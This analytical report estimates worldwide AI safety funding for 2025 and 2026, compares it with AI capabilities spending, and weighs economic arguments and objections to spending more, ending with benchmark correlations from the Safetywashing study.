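Most estimates start by adding up grants. Manifund launched a database of them, *Trace* (2026), in August 2026, and by November 1 it held more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. *Trace* draws on funders' own lists, American tax filings and recipients' disclosures. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and these labels may be wrong. Manifund also fills in guesses for funders that don't report. For example, it estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given away $47 million, but it can itemise only 9% of that. *Trace* puts this fund's giving for 2026 at $25 million, while Manifund expects $40 million in its bulletin.

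Even for a past year, the total from the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is uncertain. Its main AI fund lists $324 million of grants for 2025, and adding a second fund for catastrophic risks brings the total to the usually cited $409 million. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for commitments to technical safety, security, and recruiting and training people. That is more than the main fund's entire listed total, so the public database probably leaves some grants out.

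Total spending can be estimated without relying on published grants by multiplying the number of people in the field by the average cost of each. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. It also counts about 500 people working on policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organisations, up from 100 in 2022. If each of these 1,100 people cost $400,000 a year, the field would cost $440 million. At $200,000 each, it would cost $220 million, so the result depends heavily on a guess about pay and computing costs.

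McAleese's headcount is too low for some organisations and too high for others. He counted 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has over 100 technical staff alone. He counted 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at 18. He also missed many university researchers who work on safety in departments with a different name, because he looked for organisations that focus on it. But he counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

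Another approach is to count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues put the share at 1% to 3% in the journal Science in 2024. Much of the recent growth in funding came after these figures, so the share may have changed.

A count of safety papers depends on how safety is defined. A paper showing that a program for recognising pedestrians fails in fog would qualify under a broad definition, but not under one limited to loss of human control. The count also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a two-year study, and it leaves out work that AI companies do not publish.

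A company's use of computing power can show how it divides its resources between safety and capabilities. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing for safety, from one week in July 2026, implies that other research used about sixteen times as much. This gap is far smaller than any comparison of grants with data centre spending would show. But the figure covers only one company, and it undercounts research that needs many people and few chips.

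### Earlier estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism put AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. That figure must have left out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, since one year's payment of $10 million would have exceeded it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from the effective altruism movement. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, put 2020 spending on reducing risks from AI at between $10 million and $50 million.

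These estimates use different definitions, so the rise from $9 million to $40 million doesn't mean that spending more than quadrupled in two years.

McAleese later made a more detailed count using the grants databases of the main catastrophic-risk funders. He picked out the AI safety grants and removed the money Open Philanthropy had given to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting it twice. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. He excluded work on bias, privacy, jobs and disinformation.

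He then estimated what companies spent on their own safety teams. He guessed the size of each team, multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood Research spent 3.3 times. His estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because companies use much more computing than nonprofits do.

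University spending was the hardest to estimate. McAleese's estimates for academic work not already funded by the effective altruism movement ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, mainly because universities do a great deal of research on related subjects, such as making systems reliable or explaining their decisions. He settled on $1 million a year, plus $10 million for 2023 from the National Science Foundation's safety programme. All these components come to a little over $120 million for 2023.

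*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) cites an estimate of just over $100 million in AI safety funding worldwide for 2024. Coefficient, the largest donor, says it alone committed $168 million that year. The global estimate may have used a narrower definition or the incomplete public database, but either way it is too low as a total for everything donors now call AI safety.

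### A range for 2025 and 2026

The figures in Manifund's table of funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The table below adjusts those figures and adds government money.

| Source, in millions of dollars | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324 | 409 | 527 | 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 34 | 34 | 63 |
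| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Other donors | 18 | 63 | 63 | 319 |
| Governments | 102 | 129 | 90 | 117 |
| Total | 533 | 695 | 774 | 1,949 |

Coefficient accounts for about half of the high total for 2026. It said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion during the year, including $352 million in August. The low figure counts only grants that outsiders can identify. The public database lists $287 million of these, and three more were missing from it: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The low figure is probably much too low, because it leaves out commitments that Coefficient hasn't itemised.

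The other large differences come from planned giving. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate for its AI resilience programme, only part of which is AI safety. The foundation had not published a list of resilience grants by November 1, so the low estimate includes nothing from it. The low estimate also assumes that Longview and the smaller donors only repeated their 2025 giving.

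The high figure for other donors includes $100 million from the Astralis Foundation, a British organisation with a Swedish sister foundation. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors to support AI safety in Europe and Asia. In August it said it had "mobilized" over $60 million in 2026, which could mean money raised rather than granted. The high figure also includes $45 million from Lightcone Commons, whose first round more than doubled in size, and up to $100 million from Macroscopic across all its causes.

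The government rows cover AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The high figures also include the average yearly funding for Canada's institute and for a programme on mathematical proofs of safety run by ARIA, a British research agency. They leave out the European AI Office because its published figure isn't annual.

To avoid double counting, the table leaves out BlueDot Impact and Manifund's own platform, which mostly pass on money from other donors. It also has no separate row for Britain's Alignment Project, since much of its money comes from bodies already in the table. The high total may still count some money twice, because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million round in 2026. The low figure leaves out his share in case Coefficient's total already includes it. Removing it from the high total would lower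 that total by less than 2%.

Multi-year grants distort the 2026 figures more. Coefficient announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, but Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third. Redwood's grant covers two years. If Coefficient's 2026 commitments covered two years on average, it would be contributing about $500 million to a single year's work, and the high total would fall to roughly $1.45 billion.

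### What the range leaves out

Companies' in-house work is by far the largest omission. When McAleese made his estimate, Anthropic had 164 employees, and he guessed that 10 to 40 of them worked on safety. By September 2026 it had about 5,300. If the same proportion still worked on safety, that would be about 320 to 1,290 people, who would cost $190 million to $780 million a year at his figure of $600,000 each.

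The proportion has probably fallen, because a company with many customers needs more salespeople and support staff. But pay has risen, and $600,000 may not cover the computing each researcher now uses. In-house work at all the companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, could plausibly have cost more in 2025 than all donor and government funding combined. It could also have cost much less if the companies count fewer people as safety staff than McAleese assumed.

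The range also excludes most AI ethics research. Humanity AI's pledge would add an average of $100 million a year if its members pay it in full, though only part of that would go to research.

Donated computing would add to the total, but it is hard to price. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that it values at an average of $50 million a year.

Research funded from ordinary university budgets is missing too, as is most work in China. Several Chinese institutes describe their work as AI safety, but McAleese's count of organisations left many of them out. A worldwide total built mainly from American and British databases will therefore be too low, even if every entry is correct.

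### Choosing what to compare it with

AI companies don't report comparable figures for what they spend on research to make their models more powerful. A crude substitute is OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026, $45 billion, plus Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the year, which would reach about $18 billion if the second half matched the first. The total of about $63 billion includes the cost of serving customers and some safety research, and it omits Google, Meta and xAI.

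Figures for private investment are easier to find. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025. That total includes investment in companies that use AI for medicine or advertising as well as those that build the most advanced models, but not the profits that Google and Microsoft put into their own AI.

Capital expenditure is the largest measure of spending on capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected American AI capital expenditure to exceed $600 billion that year. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July, so $725 billion is probably now a little low.

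The next table divides each of these by the range of safety funding for the same year.

| Compared with | Amount | Dollars per dollar of safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cash burn and Anthropic's computing, 2026 | $63 billion | 32 to 81 |
| American private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | 410 to 540 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2025 | $410 billion | 590 to 770 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | $725 billion | 370 to 940 |

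The choice of safety figure matters as much as the choice of comparison, and can change the ratio fivefold. The four companies spend about 3,600 times as much as is spent on safety if the safety figure includes only $200 million of independent technical research in 2026, and 725 times as much if it is $1 billion of grants.

Capital expenditure overstates the resources that go into more powerful AI in any one year. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and data centres also run search engines, email and other companies' websites. Some of the chips will run safety experiments. Chips and buildings also last for several years, while a researcher's annual salary covers one year of work. If the $725 billion of assets lasted five years on average, they would cost $145 billion a year, and the ratio to 2026 safety funding would fall to between 74 and 187.

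Adding private investment to capital expenditure would count some money twice. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI startup, which pays Microsoft $8 billion of it for computing, and Microsoft spends that $8 billion on a data centre. The two totals would add up to $18 billion, though investors supplied only $10 billion.

Comparisons can also mix up periods. Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI over twelve years with $285.9 billion of private investment in one year, which is about fourteen times as much. This understates the gap, because private investment was almost fifty times the $5.86 billion of public money in 2024 alone.

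### Testing 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1

People who argue for more safety funding often quote a single ratio, and one of the best known is that $2,000 is spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it safe. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits this ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The quoted claim doesn't give a year or define either kind of spending.

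The ratio was reasonable for 2024 if safety spending was just over $100 million, as estimated, because that implies a little over $200 billion for capabilities. For 2025, dividing the four companies' $410 billion by 2,000 gives $205 million, less than two-fifths of even the low estimate of donor and government funding. So the ratio can hold for 2025 only if safety is defined narrowly, for example as technical research outside the companies and governments, and all capital expenditure is counted as capabilities spending.

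A ratio of 10,000 to 1 also circulates, but it's harder to trace to a calculation. With $725 billion in capabilities spending planned for 2026, that ratio would put safety spending at $72.5 million, which is less than half of the Resolution grant and less than AISI's budget for the year. For the ratio to hold at the low estimate of safety funding for 2026, capabilities spending would have to be more than $7.7 trillion.

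The ratio of 1 to 10,000 doesn't fit Ord's figures for 2020 well either. Safety spending of $10 million to $50 million would imply $100 billion to $500 billion for capabilities, probably much more than anyone was then spending on advanced AI. A defender of the ratio could count even less work as safety spending, for example only independent research on preventing human extinction. The ratio would then describe a small part of the field, and anyone quoting it should say so.

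Ratios from different years can also hide growth on both sides. The four companies' planned capital expenditure rose by 77% from 2025 to 2026. Safety funding rose by about 45% on the low estimates and about 180% on the high ones. Capital expenditure therefore grew from 770 to 940 times safety funding on the low estimates, but fell from 590 to 370 times on the high ones. Safety funding grew faster than capital expenditure in 2026 only if donors carried out enough of their plans.

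## What is the case for spending more, and how much would be enough?

Anyone arguing for more safety funding has to explain why current funders would spend too little and what the extra money would achieve. The gap between capabilities spending and safety funding doesn't by itself show that safety gets too little. An airline spends far more on fuel than on inspections, and it may still inspect its planes well enough.

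### Harm that falls on other people

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the cost with its own gain. Suppose a $10 million project would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain $40 million from the project, but the company would lose $6 million, so it has a financial reason not to do it. Economists call the $46 million of harm to others an externality.

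According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Many of the people harmed are not customers. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

Safety knowledge also benefits people who didn't pay for it. If a company spends $10 million learning how to stop models from hiding their mistakes and publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, but if it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay less safe. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

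Companies have some commercial incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because the agencies don't pay it the full value of a safer model. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which customers have never experienced and can't easily avoid by choosing another company.

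Drug companies also compete, yet they spend heavily on testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, legal liability, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. AI companies face weaker versions of all these pressures. Laws could strengthen them without new grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, proposes requiring companies that build the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophe, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

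The best objection is that a large enough disaster would ruin the company too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leader eventually waits for safety knowledge to catch up, even without government intervention. At levels in between, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because one can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

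However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different model. In that model, the danger affects every competitor's calculation in the same way, so it cancels out and doesn't change when they deploy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described this reasoning to Gilson (2026), saying that a company may think the outcome will be the same even if it slows down, so it might as well stay in the race. Whether a shared danger restrains companies therefore depends largely on whether each expects its rivals to slow down in response.

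Even a company that does hold back is mainly protecting its own future. A company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The company's managers would care about their own lives and probably other people's, but its accounts would reflect less than a thousandth of the damage.

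The externality argument supports limits on speed as well as more spending. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing each can use for capability research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If each company must instead use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%, the risk falls only to 53.6%. These percentages come from a scenario that forecasters wrote and aren't estimates of the real risk, but they show how a large increase in safety work could reduce risk much less than slowing down.

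### What a finding is worth

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of what it finds. Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm. Delaying the release to find and fix the flaw would cost $200 million. Without more information, the company should release the model, because the expected cost of doing so is $100 million.

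A test that costs $5 million and always gives the right answer would bring the total expected cost to $25 million, a saving of $75 million. Nine times out of ten, the company would release a sound model. One time in ten, it would pay $200 million for a delay, so delays would cost $20 million on average, and the test itself adds the other $5 million. The table also shows a less accurate test that misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound models.

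| Situation | Expected harm and delay | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, release | $100 million | — | $100 million |
| No test, always delay | $200 million | — | $200 million |
| Perfect test, delay if it finds a flaw | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Poorer test, delay if it flags a flaw | $80 million | $5 million | $85 million |
| Perfect test, but nobody can delay the release | $100 million | $5 million | $105 million |

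The less accurate test is still worth buying, but even the perfect test wastes $5 million if the release goes ahead whatever the result. This is the main objection to spending more on monitoring now. Britain's AI Security Institute can't block a release, and most outside evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them.

Cheap tests of serious dangers can still be worthwhile when the evaluator has little power to make anyone act on the results. In this example, a perfect test pays for itself if there is more than a one in sixteen chance that someone will act on a bad result. Developers already fix some of the weaknesses that outside testers report, without any legal order.

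Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to a finding. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for "if-then" commitments, in which a company states which safety measures it will take if tests find a particular dangerous capability. They also want governments to be able to halt development until adequate protections are ready. Money spent on tests would then do more good, because a company would find it harder to explain away a result it disliked.

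Monitoring sometimes begins before anyone can act on what it finds. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020. According to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), serious work on deflecting one began only in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. The catalogue is far more useful now that deflection is possible. But Congress barely funded the search at first, so this isn't a clear case of monitoring leading to funding for a remedy. NASA also didn't face the commercial pressure that an AI regulator would, because nobody profits from an approaching asteroid.

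### Early money in a small field

If funders choose well, they pay for the best projects first, and each extra dollar goes to something a little less useful. A dollar should therefore do the most good in a neglected field. AI safety was once such a field. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relied mostly on donations, as the most important source of funding. The book's author paid for his own research out of his pension.

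Safety funding was a little over $120 million in 2023 and will probably be between $770 million and $1.95 billion in 2026. If, as a rough rule, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the field's total funding, an extra dollar in 2026 would do between a sixth and a sixteenth as much good as one in 2023. The case for spending more is weaker than it was, although parts of the field, such as incident databases, are still short of money.

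A field can also be small because it has few projects worth funding. Low funding is only a reason to look for good projects, and someone still has to show that they exist.

Asteroid defence is an encouraging example. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024, and guesses that this halved the risk of devastation from an asteroid, a reduction that will last with some upkeep. Few people had worked seriously on deflection before then. But engineers knew what deflecting an asteroid would involve, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what would make a very advanced system safe.

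Another argument for spending early doesn't depend on the field being small. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, treats safety knowledge as something that builds up and protects every later model. A method discovered this year can make the next five models safer, but would help none of them if it were discovered in five years. If the danger rises with each new model, funders have a reason to spend soon, however much others are giving.

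### How Jones works out an amount

None of these arguments gives a figure for how much to spend, but economists get one by valuing small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average, so economists put the value of a life at $10 million. Cutting a 1% risk of death by a tenth, to 0.9%, is then worth $10,000 a person. Removing the risk entirely is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

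In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

In his model, a typical person divides an income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of a normal life. The person should keep spending until the last dollar would bring as much benefit as consumption as it does by improving the chance of survival. Jones writes this condition as

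s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. The value of the rest of one's life, v, is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a v of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 1.8% of income.

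Jones then replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each extra dollar removes slightly less risk than the one before, and some risk remains however much people spend. The table shows his baseline and the ranges he used in 10 million simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
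| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight given to future generations | None | None |

In the baseline case, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the results when one input changes at a time.

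| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

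More effective spending can reduce the best amount to spend, because less money then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. The best amount is zero if spending is ineffective enough or the risk is small enough, as happened in 33% of the simulations. The average across all simulations was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of them the best amount was at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones was more cautious in slides from August 2025, where he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion. That is about fifty times the high estimate of safety funding for 2026.

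These sums needn't all go to research. The Covid figure is mostly lost economic activity, and slowing AI down is one of the measures Jones suggests.

### Do the large figures hold up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple arithmetic behind it. Jones notes in the slides that in the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. The spending would cost about $85,000 a person, more than three times as much.

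The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in Jones's equation, where ten years of spending appears to cost only as much as one year, while the value of the lives saved counts in full. With this corrected and the other baseline inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. It becomes positive at a risk of about 2.4%, and reaches 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending on the scale he proposes may therefore be justified, but this seems to depend on the risk being close to the survey's figures rather than the cautious 1% he starts from.

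Chevalier, another economist, questioned the argument by looking at what the United States actually pays to reduce a risk of this kind. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending on asteroid defence saved roughly 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years, or one for every $750,000. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now. The gap suggests that voters and politicians won't pay nearly as much as Jones thinks the country should, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

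Chevalier also points out that a country can keep most of the benefit of a vaccine programme for its own citizens, but preventing human extinction benefits every country. Each government can therefore wait for another to pay first, so the externality that leads companies to underspend affects governments too.

In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He adds that an AI this valuable to people would have no reason to fear them, and so no reason to kill them. This second argument applies only to an AI that kills in self-defence. It doesn't address the risk that someone uses AI to design a virus, and Gans himself thinks malicious use deserves more attention.

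Other work supports more spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even at risk estimates as low as those of the AI scientist Yann LeCun. They call current underinvestment "colossal". But their figure assumes that spending could prevent extinction, and isn't evidence that it could. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting people who might live in the distant future.

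The case for a smaller increase is much easier to make. An extra $2 billion, enough to double the field's funding even on the high estimate for 2026, would cost about $6 per American. At $10 million a life, it would be worth paying if it cut the risk of everyone dying by 1 in 1.7 million, or by about 1 in 130,000 at Chevalier's $0.75 million.

On Jones's baseline curve, $2 billion would reduce the risk by only about 1 in 4.5 million, because the first billions are hardly more useful on that curve than the hundredth billion. If good projects are still waiting for money, the next $2 billion could easily be three times as effective, which would be enough for it to pay for itself. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the decision has to be based on judgments of the projects themselves and of how many good ones are left.

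### A third of research budgets

In a 2024 paper in Science, Bengio and colleagues proposed a simpler target, calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper's 25 authors include Bengio, two other Turing Award winners, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

They based the proposal on the size of the danger and on how little safety research had been done, citing safety's 1% to 3% share of AI publications. They argued that training bigger models with more computing power can improve capabilities but wouldn't alone solve problems such as understanding how a model reaches its decisions. They also thought that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. The one-third figure is their judgment that safety should receive funding comparable to capabilities, not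 a calculation from these arguments.

Suppose that half of the roughly $63 billion for OpenAI's cash burn and Anthropic's computing in 2026 went to research. A third of that research spending would be about $10 billion a year from two companies, at least five times what donors and governments together are likely to provide.

None of the published figures comes close to a third. Anthropic's 6% of research computing is a cautious count, but the true share would have to be more than five times as high to reach the target. Even OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% fell short. Britain comes closer than the United States, with about 12% of the funding in its national AI plan going to the AI Security Institute. Counting grants for responsible AI would raise Britain's share somewhat, because the proposal covers ethics as well as safety.

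Safety spending set as a fixed share of a company's research budget would grow with that budget, so it wouldn't fall further behind each year. But a fixed share also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on safety and another 25% on making its models follow instructions more reliably. If it counted both as safety, it could meet the target without changing its research.

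Someone also has to give up the money or the chips. Gan's paper on computing compares taking chips from customers with taking them from capability research. In his scenario, taking them from customers works better if research chips can serve customers once the research is finished, because customers then lose more from a delay in research. But in one company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, he finds that taking chips from capability research would cause a smaller loss, and it would also give safety researchers more time before the next model.

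## What are the objections to spending more on hazard monitoring?

Even if companies and governments underinvest in preventing AI disasters, extra money for hazard monitoring could do little good. It could come at the expense of people AI already harms, or pay for work that makes AI more powerful. It could arrive faster than anyone can spend it sensibly, produce findings that nobody acts on, or save fewer lives than the same sum spent on fighting malaria.

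### Harms that are already happening

In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR made the first objection in an article titled "AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype." Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, compared talk of extinction to a ghost story that distracts from what regulators need to fix. An editorial in Nature made a similar argument, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes.

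If these critics are right, people who hear about the risk of extinction from AI would worry less about harms such as bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing immediate harms, how likely those harms were, or how large their impact would be. In the table, a negative number means the extinction headlines made people take immediate harms less seriously.

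| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

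The p-value, adjusted here for the number of comparisons, is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The only negative result had a p-value just above 0.05, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measure with more people.

Polls also suggest that people can worry about both near-term harms and extinction. According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor reported in October 2026 that 80% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. People who campaign about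 extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

But a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a foundation that spends more on one has less to spend on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

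The funding record so far offers little support for the critics. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League about $980,000 in three grants between 2019 and 2021. In August 2023, three months after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction, it gave the League another $1.33 million. The foundations' joint pledges of $200 million and $500 million came later. Ethics funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, but most catastrophic-risk money comes from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who would probably not have given it to civil rights groups.

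*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics blame talk of extinction for increasing hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, critics would still have to show that this money left fewer resources for dealing with present harms.

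Direct competition is easier to find within a single budget. The Packard Foundation paid for its dialogues on AI risk from "Special Initiatives" in 2025, but in 2026 the $150,000 came from its programme for just societies, democracy and rights, and a civil rights group could have applied for that money. Britain's government announced in February 2025 that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's testers have limited time, and the government had decided which dangers they would work on.

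The objection is therefore weak when applied to public concern or private donors, but stronger when applied to public bodies with one staff and one budget. It also applies only to monitoring some kinds of hazard. An incident database can record a wrongful arrest as easily as an escaped AI agent, so more money for its editors would help Bender's side of the argument as much as anyone's.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

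A safety grant can end up paying for a better product. People prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy users also tends to make it more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to describe developers or researchers presenting such improvements as progress on safety. The paper measures how often popular safety tests make this possible.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every test on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.

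Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety test. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give about zero. They treated correlations below 40% as low. Two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

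| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people's preferences are met, as judged by a model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Overseeing systems on hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
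| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

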